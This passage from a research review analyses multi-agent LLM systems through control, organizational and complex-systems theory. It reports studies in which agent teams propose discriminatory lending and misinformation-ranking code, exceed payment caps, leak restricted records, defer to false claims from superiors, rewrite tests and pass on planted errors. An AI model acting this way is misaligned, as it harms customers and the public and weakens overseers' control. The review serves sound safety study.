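On factual questions, delay did not produce the predicted oscillation. Three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B debated questions that the model had answered wrongly on its own, against a majority that held a wrong answer. Convergence was about 0.8 with a verifier that had evidence and moderate strength, about 0.4 with one whose corrections the agents had to adopt wholesale, and 0 with a critic that had no evidence. In a separate set of debates with delays of zero, one and six rounds, the swings did not grow with the delay. They occurred even with an immediate verifier and vanished when the wrong majority was removed. The paper's explanation is that an agent that reaches the right answer in such tasks stays there, while a numerical estimate can pass the right value and keep going. Most software repair is probably closer to the factual questions, because a test passes or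 fails. Late test results would then waste rounds more often than they would cause growing swings.

The paper also recommends placing a limited number of correctors one at a time, each where it most reduces the group's average error. The chosen places tend to be agents that link separate clusters or influence many others. This method achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in error. In a simulated chain of three groups of five agents, eight correctors placed this way cut the error measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for placement at the agents with the most connections. The advantage over random placement is small, and the paper includes no test of this advice on language models.

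### Loops that settle and loops that wander

In some loops, a model keeps rewriting its own output with no verifier or target. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, treats such a loop as a dynamical system and examines whether its text settles. An embedding model converts each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity between two embeddings approximates how close the two texts are in meaning.

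Tacheny ran an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek for 50 steps on one sentence about the power of music to connect people. When the model was told to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly, each version had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 to the previous one. Similarity to the original sentence settled at about 0.75. The loop therefore converged, but only after the meaning had shifted somewhat despite the instruction.

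When the instruction was to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea, the similarity between successive versions fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6. Similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and the outputs never formed a cluster. The text wandered, though one might expect repeated negation to alternate between a claim and its opposite.

Both loops used the same model, so the instruction caused the difference. The evidence is limited to one small model, one starting sentence and one reported trajectory per instruction, and the wandering text might have settled after more than 50 steps. If the pattern holds more widely, a reviewer told to suggest improvements may let the patch settle, while one told to challenge the approach every time may keep the coder revising until the run reaches its 20-round limit.

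### The harness as controller

Unlike a bare rewriting loop, a coding agent has a harness that can test the output and act on the result. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent's reliability over long tasks therefore depends heavily on its harness. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but what happens after a mistake depends on whether the harness detects it, puts the error message in the model's input, or restores an earlier version.

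They define three properties of the harness that should matter. The harness is stable if the system's expected distance from states consistent with the goal never grows. Context drift is how far the model's input has moved from its original, task-relevant content. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the correction reaching the model. If a tool breaks at step 4 and the coder receives the error message at step 7, the lag is three steps.

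Zhang and colleagues compared the influence of harness and model by running three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to any of the last ten states. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

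| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. Each model came first with one of the harnesses, and the full harness helped GLM-5.1 more than the other two models, so an observer can't predict a score from the model or the harness alone.

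The size of the gap depends on the design, because the researchers chose models with similar scores and a minimal harness. Some changes in rank may be chance, since a few of the differences between models are only half a point. The results show that the harness matters, but they don't test the control-theoretic explanation, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure their proposed indicators of stability, drift and lag in these runs.

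### When an agent can change its own controller

A harness with fixed rules is the simplest case. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study AI inside physical control systems, such as vehicles, and define agency as the authority to change parts of the control system while it runs. By this definition, a system that steers itself by a fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency. They distinguish five levels of agency, each including the powers of those below it. The examples apply these levels to the repair system.

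| Level | What the AI can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The coder always follows the same procedure |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | The coder stores lessons from earlier rounds |
| 3 | Which strategy or tool it uses | The coder switches between editing by hand and using a library |
| 4 | How the parts connect | The planner adds a second reviewer |
| 5 | The goals | The planner redefines what counts as fixed |

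Each new power adds a way to lose stability. At level 3 the danger is that switching between two stable controllers can make the system unstable. Suppose a program has two settings with errors *x* and *y*. Controller A sets *y* to zero but sets *x* to twice the old value of *y*. Controller B sets *x* to zero but sets *y* to twice the old value of *x*. If either controller acts twice in a row, both errors disappear. If they alternate, the remaining error doubles with each action.

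The standard remedy is to require a minimum average time between switches. Eslami and Yu prove that faster adaptation and longer delays increase this minimum, because adaptation, delay and switching all reduce the same stability margin. Suppose the error measure would decay at a rate of 1 per minute with a fixed controller, and that adaptation reduces this rate by 0.3 and delay by 0.2, leaving 0.5. If a switch can double the error measure, the system must average more than ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 minutes between switches, compared with about 0.7 minutes without adaptation or delay. When different agents control adaptation, delay and switching, no single agent can check whether their combined effect stays within the stability margin, so something has to supervise all of them.

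Eslami and Yu illustrate the danger with a small Google model that wrote a rule for choosing between two stabilizing controllers. The rule switched whenever one variable crossed 0.55, with no minimum time between switches, and they report that rapid switching at the threshold made the system unstable. The published equations don't seem to produce this result. From the stated starting point, the variable falls past the threshold once, after which one stable controller stays active and the system should settle. The simulation may include a term that the equations omit, but the theorem doesn't depend on this example.

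Eslami and Yu propose treating the language model as a source of suggestions, which ordinary code accepts only if they respect limits on how fast parameters change and how often controllers switch. This meets de Macedo's requirement that a harness have a control that works whether or not the model obeys. However, someone has to set those limits, and Eslami and Yu say the required bounds may be hard to establish for language models. Meeting their condition guarantees stability, but a system that fails it may also be stable.

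### What the theory can't yet measure

The obvious state of the coder's timeout is its length in seconds. The state of a software repair is mostly text and code, and researchers have no agreed way to reduce it to a number they can track. Tacheny doesn't claim that embeddings are the true state of a text loop, and notes that researchers can't verify the conditions of the classical stability theorems for a language model.

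Researchers also disagree about which part is the controller. Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as the controller. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend using a language model as a slow supervisor that adjusts the goals and limits of a fast conventional controller. For training with human feedback, Nosrati and colleagues treat the model as the system under control, the feedback as the signal and the training algorithm as the controller. These descriptions can all be useful, but a stability result for one does not establish stability for the others.

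Even with an agreed state, engineers would need to know how wrong the model can be. Du and Chan use the standard result that if a loop is stable and its disturbances have a known maximum size, the error stays within a range proportional to that size. Some features of language models fit this approach well. A slow response is a delay, and a failed call is like a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous settings. But a model can be confident and wrong, so its stated confidence gives no reliable limit on its errors. Du and Chan regard establishing such a limit as the field's most important open theoretical problem. They also ask what the rounding error of a sentence would be, since text has no equivalent of a measurement accurate to two decimal places.

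A stability proof is possible if the designer removes text from the state. *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that defends company networks. Ordinary code computes one number in the system's state, the attacker's best remaining prospect, from a map of possible attack routes. If the defense blocks a route's two steps with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the most valuable step is worth 0.9 to the attacker, the route's value is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The language model only chooses defensive measures from a fixed list, and the harness ignores any choice that isn't on it.

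For this design, Prinos and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof that the loop is stable with any controller that chooses from the list. In 40 runs on real data, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 always reduced the attacker's prospect to 0.34, compared with 0.84 for a simple rule that took the best-looking measure each time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also stayed within the list but ended with worse defenses, so stability doesn't guarantee a good result. The researchers work for a security company, Horizon3.ai, whose product supplied the attack data. Their method transfers to the repair system only if someone can compute how far the code is from correct and list every permitted edit in advance, which nobody can do for most bugs.

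Control theory keeps part of expected-utility theory's assumption of an objective, because stability is defined around a target. Zhang and colleagues' definition needs a distance from states consistent with the goal, and reducing that distance resembles raising a utility. Eslami and Yu derived both controllers in their simulation by minimizing a cost function. But control theory assumes much less than expected-utility theory does. An engineer has to name a target for each loop, but doesn't have to assume that the whole system ranks every possible outcome or assigns probabilities to outcomes. Different loops in one system may have different targets, as the coder's and the reviewer's do.

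Assuming a fixed control rule supports fewer predictions than assuming a maximizer. A maximizer switches to another route when someone blocks the first, but with a fixed rule we can predict only that the error will persist, because the rule doesn't search for alternatives. A language model in the loop may well search for one, and at Eslami and Yu's fifth level it may change the target instead, so the loop could be stable around a goal that the user never set.

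## What does organizational theory predict about teams of agents?

Control theory can analyze the coder's loop and the reviewer's loop separately, but when the two conflict, the outcome of a run depends on which one prevails. Organizational theory studies how firms, armies and governments divide work and settle such conflicts. To predict an outcome with it, an observer has to know what each member does, what it can see and whom it can overrule.

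### Three explanations of one decision

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with three models. In the rational-actor model, a state is like one person who picks the best means to an end. In the organizational-process model, a state's actions are the output of routines. In the governmental-politics model, they result from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests.

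The Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in secret but did not camouflage the launch sites. That is a strange choice for a single rational actor, but less strange if the crews built the sites as they did at home, where nobody needed to hide them. The American decision to blockade the island instead of bombing it fits the bargaining model better, because it came out of days of argument among the president's advisers.

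All three models apply to the repair system. Suppose a run ends in round 3 with a patch that deletes the date check, so the shop now accepts 31 February as well as 29 February. The plan asked only for 29 February to work, and the tester tested only that. The reviewer objected in round 2 but approved the patch in round 3, after the coder pointed to the plan.

If the system is one rational actor, it judged that a better patch was not worth the cost of another round, so with cheaper rounds it should work longer and deliver a better patch. If the patch is the output of routines, cheaper rounds will change nothing, because no component has information about what a round costs, but telling the tester to include dates that must stay invalid would prevent the failure. If the patch came from bargaining, it went through because the reviewer's objection lapsed when the coder replied. A harness that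 kept each objection open until a new test covered it would then change the outcome, even with the same plan.

A developer can check these forecasts, which Allison couldn't do with his. The routines are in the prompts and the harness code, the trajectory records the agents' argument, and the developer can run the agents on the same bug a hundred times with one rule changed.

### Limited attention and divided work

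The economist Herbert Simon argued that people can't choose the way expected-utility theory requires, because their knowledge, attention and ability to calculate are limited. Under this *bounded rationality*, they search until they find an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. The repair system satisfices by design, so if deleting a date check and adding a proper leap-year rule would both pass, the user gets whichever fix the coder writes first.

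In Simon's account, an organization copes with limited attention by splitting a problem into parts and giving each member some premises to take for granted, as the coder does with the plan. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) describes a design for agent teams that is also based on limited attention, in which each agent gets only the documents and tools its task needs. The drawback is that someone has to decide what each member needs to know, and the rest is lost at the hand-off.

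Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured such losses in simulated workplaces, running each with ten different models. In one workplace, a finance manager says in a meeting that he personally favors an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. Agents then pass this on in a summary, a customer record, a forecast and finally an email for the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the email misstated the discount's status, for example by presenting it as approved.

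The error usually entered in the customer record. Only 2% of the first summaries misstated the decision, compared with 29% of the customer records written next. A status field may leave too little room for "in favor, but not approved". Later steps caught 60 of the 96 errors that hand-offs introduced, so the error rate at a single step overstates how many errors reach the customer.

When authority is divided, a team can also break a rule that no single member breaks. In another of the workplaces, five service agents could each compensate a customer up to their own approval limit, and a shared cap applied to the total. The payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could look up the policy and the customer's payment history, but nothing forced them to use this information before paying.

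In a third workplace, an agent relayed questions to a specialist with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, the person asking received information they had no right to see. The specialist could have asked what that person was allowed to see, but never did. Performance ratings leaked in 21 of 30 runs, and salaries in none. An observer who knows only the formal permissions would miss that difference.

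### Rewarding what is measured

Economists analyze delegation as a principal–agent problem. The principal hands work to an agent, meaning anyone who acts on another's behalf. The agent may have its own interests, and the principal can observe only part of what it does. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure.

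A simplified version of their model shows the effect. A programmer spends *t*₁ hours on work that the tests measure and *t*₂ hours on work that they don't, such as keeping the code readable. Both kinds are equally tiring, and the programmer would willingly work 4 hours without a bonus. If the employer pays a bonus of β for each measured hour, the programmer's payoff on top of the fixed salary is:

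β · *t*₁ − (*t*₁ + *t*₂ − 4)² / 2

Without a bonus, the programmer works 4 hours and doesn't mind how they are split, so the employer can ask for 2 hours on each part. With a bonus of 1, the programmer earns more by moving hours from unmeasured to measured work, with no extra effort. The programmer now works 5 hours, all on the measured part, so the employer gets more work in total but no readable code. If the employer needs both kinds of work, a fixed salary is better than any bonus, even though half of the job is easy to measure.

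This derivation assumes that the programmer maximizes utility, so principal–agent theory relies on the expected-utility model, which a composite agent may not fit. The repair system's coder is not paid, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, in which models wrote no better for a prize they preferred, gives reason to doubt that promising it a bonus would improve its work.

Selection can have the same effect even when no agent is maximizing anything. Suppose the coder writes careful patches and corner-cutting patches equally often, and that 40% of the careful ones and 80% of the corner-cutting ones pass the tests. If the loop delivers the first patch that passes, two-thirds of the delivered patches will cut corners (0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8)), although the coder has no preference for them. Training that rewards passing tests can also push a model toward cutting corners over many tasks.

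Ma and colleagues' payment experiment fits the prediction. When the conditions put more pressure on performance, agents made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. The result doesn't show why. The agents may have weighed a reward or followed the emphasis of their instructions.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents with monitoring, prizes and sanctions, so that obeying the rules becomes each agent's best response. This works only if the agents respond to payoffs. The paper supports this assumption with the coherent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models, but Zhou and Ackerman's result weakens that evidence. Zhu's alternative doesn't depend on payoffs. Code outside the model grants each agent temporary permission to read, write or approve specific things, and refuses everything else.

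### A team of well-behaved models

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaves as well as one of its members alone. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single model and to a team built from that model.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy answers a client's request for a business plan. Each task is based on a case that a US federal agency brought against a company or person, for example over discriminatory lending or selling drugs for unapproved uses. The team's managers, specialists and interns work by email. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single model the same list of roles and told it to simulate their deliberations.

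The other two tasks are software projects. One system recommends news articles, and false stories tend to get more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divides the work into tickets, and the coders approve one another's code.

The researchers scored the software by running it. A panel of seven language models gave each business plan one score from 1 to 7 for business value and another for ethics. The ethics score measures how well a plan follows Anthropic's constitution, the published principles on which the company trains its Claude models.

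One client is a bank that wants to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, who are poorer households and minority communities that keep refinancing their loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 refused and proposed fair loan products instead, scoring 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents running the same model proposed to find such borrowers by targeting zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, and to prepare documents defending the practice to regulators. The team scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

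Across the ten consultancy tasks, the single Opus 4.1 agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the team. Part of this gap arises because single agents refuse more often, and refusals score close to 7. Without the refusals, the gap is 2.27 points, so most of the gap comes from the content of the plans.

Because language models did the grading, the researchers also had people rate 74 of the plans without knowing which system wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agent's plans 0.72 and the team's 0.38, while the models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap therefore doesn't come only from using models as graders. However, the raters were paid members of the public, and only one person rated each plan.

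Shen and colleagues tested five models from 2025. The table gives the ethics gap between a single agent and a team on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was large for Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, particularly in Sonnet runs whose prompts told agents to ignore ethics. Claude Opus 4.5 showed it mainly in one setting.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy tasks | 0.48 | 0.05 |
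| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings. GPT-5-mini's teams worked badly, partly because the agents often failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI did not train these models on Anthropic's constitution, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published rules and found a difference in only some scenarios.

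### Why the team did worse

One of the two likely causes Shen and colleagues found in the transcripts is the division of work, as bounded rationality would lead us to expect. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents assigned to produce a financial projection or search the web did not consider them. Constraints tended to disappear when nobody wrote them into a subtask.

The clearest case is the news task, where one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimize misinformation while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were likely to be false. As a result, 88% of the team's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent, and this could happen without any component having a harmful goal.

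The other cause is failed coordination. In the consultancy, some agents objected to a plan, and the others ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In a software run, a coder asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximized misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict. Agents trained to be helpful seem to accommodate one another, often by adding a caveat to a bad proposal instead of rejecting it. These cases fit Allison's bargaining model, except that the usual motives don't explain the outcome, because no agent on the team stood to gain.

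Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review do not close the gap, but they give no figures. Their evidence is transcripts in which reviewers ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking for conflicts. They also inferred the two causes from transcripts, not from an experiment that removes one of them.

More specific controls have worked elsewhere. Ma and colleagues used agents to diagnose each failure in their simulated workplaces and change the workflow, for example by attaching the permissions of the person asking to every delegated request. In 100 new runs with the repaired workflows, the original failure occurred 3 times. But an audit of those runs produced 30 other findings, about half of them related risks, and the retest used only one model setup.

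Shen and colleagues found that a team's size and structure made little difference to its ethics, though organizational theorists would expect them to matter. They sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different reporting lines, and the ethics gap between teams and single agents stayed roughly the same. In the software tasks, ethics dropped when one agent was replaced by several, regardless of how many. The share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics mattered more.

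The "more effective" claim in their title also needs care, because graders were told to lower the business-value score of a plan that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. The two scores are therefore partly opposed by design. The software tasks don't have this weakness and show a smaller gap in the same direction. Shen and colleagues claim only that such gaps exist in realistic settings, and their evidence supports that.

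### Common failures of agent teams

Harmful business plans are a special case. For ordinary failures, the standard catalogue comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues, who read the logs of agent teams in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They found 14 types of failure in three groups, and their annotators agreed closely on how to label them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an early set of about 200 runs:

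| Group | Share of failures | Example in the repair system |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | The coder ignores its role and rewrites the tests |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | The planner knows of a second faulty file but doesn't mention it |
| Verification | 21% | The reviewer approves a patch without running it |

Later versions of the dataset contain over 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't remove these failures, because a badly designed organization can fail even with capable members. Better instructions may not be enough either. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version of the study in which clearer roles and improved orchestration did not solve the problem. The results for Opus 4.5 complicate the claim about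 better models, since replacing the model nearly removed the ethics gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings.

The shares apply to teams that work in one shared space for one user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that represent different people and hold private information. Some of the 14 failure types, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation history, do not arise among these agents. New types appear, and an act that is loyal to one principal can be a failure for another. If the shop's repair agent had to negotiate with the payment company's agent, an observer would need a different list of failure types.

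A list of past failures can be used to predict new ones only if a team's design shows which failures to expect. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that this is feasible. In one of its cases, agents that criticized one another's answers persuaded a correct minority to change its answer. In another, agents working in sequence passed on a confident probability that none of them had checked against the evidence. Both failures follow naturally from the teams' structures, but a few case studies are weak evidence for a general method.

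### When a team beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared team structures more systematically. They ran 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark with the same tools and prompts, and matched the total number of steps so that no team could do better just by working longer. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the harness joins their outputs. A centralized team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the work among themselves, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and discussion among the agents.

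The table shows a single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower the best and worst team structures scored, relative to that rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −2% | −15% |
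| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average effect across all of them was close to zero. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns, while the team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

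For the repair system, this suggests that separate planning, coding and reviewing roles may not help. But the software results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so the best structure's 2% loss could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule for choosing a structure in advance. Teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt above that, because little is left to gain and coordination still takes effort. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations held out from fitting, compared with 20% for a random guess. But these came from the same six benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the rule works for a new kind of task.

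Predicting how well a system will perform is harder than ranking structures. The full model explained 37.3% of the variation in success among unseen combinations. A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so measuring how the agents coordinated added almost nothing to the forecast.

The study's error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized teams, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and the amplification factor did not significantly predict success once the other measures were included. The gap between the two factors is therefore weaker evidence for using an orchestrator than it seems.

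Adding members to a team also adds communication. If every member talks to every other, a team of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, which is 6 for four members and 28 for eight. Fred Brooks used this argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar turning point in teams that build web applications, where the number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. A larger team may use more tokens per agent and still produce better software.

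### How far the comparison with firms holds

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare firms with agent systems in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. In an agent system, users or providers set the goals instead of managers, and a reward function replaces contracts as the source of incentives. They warn that organizational theory needs adapting, partly because language models don't keep to an assigned role consistently over many turns.

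Zhu proposes that a practice from human organizations is worth copying only if agents have the problem it solves. Practices that deal with limited attention or coordinate interdependent tasks pass this test, while those that address status, morale or careers do not. By this test, calling a component "chief executive" achieves nothing unless the title comes with information or authority.

Separation of duties applies only partly to teams of agents. A firm has one employee request a payment and another approve it because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or share the same dishonest motive. Copies of one model share blind spots, so approval by a second copy adds less protection than approval by a second employee. A reviewer built on another model may add more. Ma and colleagues found that no model was the safest in all five workplaces they studied, and that a model's rank in one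 workplace poorly predicted its rank in another.

Rank is a harder case, because models may behave as if they had careers. In one of Ma and colleagues' workplaces, a reviewer investigated an incident wrongly blamed on an outside vendor. Reviewers repeated the false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice president with power over them. With the vice president, they also opened fewer of the records that would have refuted the claim. A smaller experiment tested title and power separately. The title alone did not raise the error rate, while power raised it by about 25 percentage points, although with 48 runs the effect of power could be chance.

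A human subordinate might defer for fear of losing a job, but a model has no job to lose. Models more likely defer because they learned from human writing how subordinates treat a superior's claims. If so, an observer who knows organizational theory would predict the deference correctly but for the wrong reason, and the prediction could fail for a model with different training. The ten models did differ widely. Faced with the powerful vice president, four of them never blamed the vendor, and one blamed it in 8 of its 12 runs.

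## What does complex-systems analysis predict about many interacting agents?

Organizational theory helps an observer who knows each member's role. But a thousand copies of the repair system working on one large program may have no roles relative to one another. One copy changes a file, and others read the change and build on it. Complex-systems analysis predicts how such a population behaves from how its members influence one another.

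Complex-systems analysis predicts a population's regime, such as agreement or lasting division, the threshold at which one regime changes to another, and the size of a cascade, meaning how far a change spreads once it starts. It doesn't predict any one agent's next action. Similarly, an epidemiologist can estimate that a third of a town will catch a virus without knowing which residents will.

### Emergence, nonlinearity and tight coupling

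An emergent property of a system arises from interactions among its parts, and no part has it alone. Suppose one copy of an agent fixes a failing page by raising a shared time limit to 30 seconds. Another copy, whose task requires quick error messages, lowers the limit to 10 seconds. The page fails again, so the first copy raises the limit again. Each copy does its job correctly, but their interaction produces an endless cycle of reversals.

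Nonlinearity means that effects are not proportional to their causes, so a slight increase in how readily agents copy one another may multiply the damage from a single mistake. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly reaches the others, leaving little time to stop it. The thousand copies are tightly coupled if every accepted change reaches all of them at once, and loosely coupled if they update once a day after a full test run, although that wait also delays corrections.

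### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents that no single component failure explains. His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

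Perrow called accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal" because they come with the design, even if they are rare. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening. He thought the remedies conflict, because tight coupling calls for central control with fixed responses, while complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise.

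Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley responded to Perrow by pointing to organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that resembled his dangerous cases but had very few serious accidents. They credited backup systems, constant training, open reporting of small errors and authority that moves to whoever knows most. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

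Backups also add parts that can interact. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Duluth set off a sabotage alarm after seeing a figure, probably a bear, on the fence. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

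For agents, the high-reliability reply depends on members who notice trouble and say so. Shen and colleagues' coder failed to do this when it approved a teammate's misinformation strategy without mentioning the conflict. A harness can partly make up for such failures. For example, ordinary code could let any one of the thousand copies halt all changes to the shared program.

### When an error spreads

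Suppose one copy writes a false rule, that the shop stores dates with the month first, and passes it to 4 other copies. Each of them adopts the rule with probability 0.2, and each copy that adopts it passes it to 4 more. One case then causes 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new cases on average. The expected total, including the original, is:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

So the error dies out after about 5 cases. In 41% of runs (0.8⁴), no other copy adopts it at all.

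If the probability of adoption rises to 0.3, the mean is 1.2 and the sum grows without limit. The error can still die out by luck. Let *q* be the probability that it does. For that to happen, each of the 4 recipients must either reject the error, with probability 0.7, or adopt it and start a line that dies out too, with probability 0.3*q*:

*q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)⁴

The smallest solution is about 0.60, so a cascade has about a 40% chance of not dying out early. In a real population, a cascade that survives eventually runs out of new recipients. If each copy picks its 4 recipients at random from a large population, the share *z* that ends up with the error solves *z* = 1 − e^(−1.2*z*), so *z* is about 31%.

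| Chance of adoption | New cases per case | Chance that the error takes hold | Typical reach among 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0% | 1.7 copies on average |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0% | 5 copies on average |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 310 copies if it takes hold |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 77% | 640 copies if it takes hold |

A developer therefore doesn't have to prevent every error from spreading. At an adoption rate of 0.3, cutting the recipients from 4 to 3 lowers the mean from 1.2 to 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1.

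The forecast also depends on whether agents respond alike. Copies of one model may all accept the same false rule or all reject it. If the 4 recipients always respond alike, the mean at an acceptance probability of 0.3 is still 1.2, but the chance that the error takes hold falls from 40% to 12%. Large cascades become rarer but no smaller, so a short record without one is weaker evidence of safety.

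### Cascades among real agents

Links between agents can spread errors, but they also let agents check one another. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates when a network can have enough links to make answers reliable but few enough that errors die out. In its example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbors' answers. If the answers are independent, an agent needs at least 16 neighbors to be right 90% of the time. If each error causes an average of 0.04 new errors per link, errors die out when agents have fewer than 25 neighbors, so 16 to 24 neighbors meets both requirements. At 0.08 per link, an error causes an average of 1.28 new errors when agents have 16 neighbors, so errors spread and no number of neighbors meets both requirements.

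If an agent divides a fixed amount of influence among its recipients, each new link weakens the others, so adding links does not raise the mean or change the threshold.

Niu and colleagues then gave a false claim to one of six copies of the model grok-4.3 and varied the number of links per agent. With 2, 4 and 5 links, the claim caused a mean of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 new cases in the first step. A third of the recipients adopted it each time, which matches the constant rate that the cascade calculation assumes. In the 12 tasks run to the end, the claim reached 20%, 33% and 33% of the other agents. The mean was above 1 in the two denser networks, but a group of six has almost no new recipients after the first step, so a threshold for large populations predicts poorly how far a claim will spread in a team that small.

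Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an error in teams of agents built with six common software frameworks by writing an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where the team had a reviewer. In two frameworks where a manager distributes the work, an error that started with the manager infected the whole team, while one that started with a worker had infection rates of 10% and 16%.

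These numbers don't apply to ordinary mistakes, because an agent has reason to trust its own instructions. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim into a message, it reached the final output in fewer than 12% of runs in all but one case, where it did so in 47%.

Xie and colleagues also derived a threshold above which an error grows: β · ρ > δ, where β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one neighbor in a round and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. The spectral radius ρ measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself. It is 5 when six agents all read one another and 0 in a chain where work only moves forward. The formula therefore predicts no growth in a chain, yet in the chain-shaped frameworks the error moved step by step through the team. An error can ruin a chain's output if each agent passes it on once, without any amplification. The researchers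 also estimated β and δ from the same curves that their model then reproduced, so the close fit is weak evidence that the model could predict how errors spread in a new team.

### Predicting a thousand agents from one

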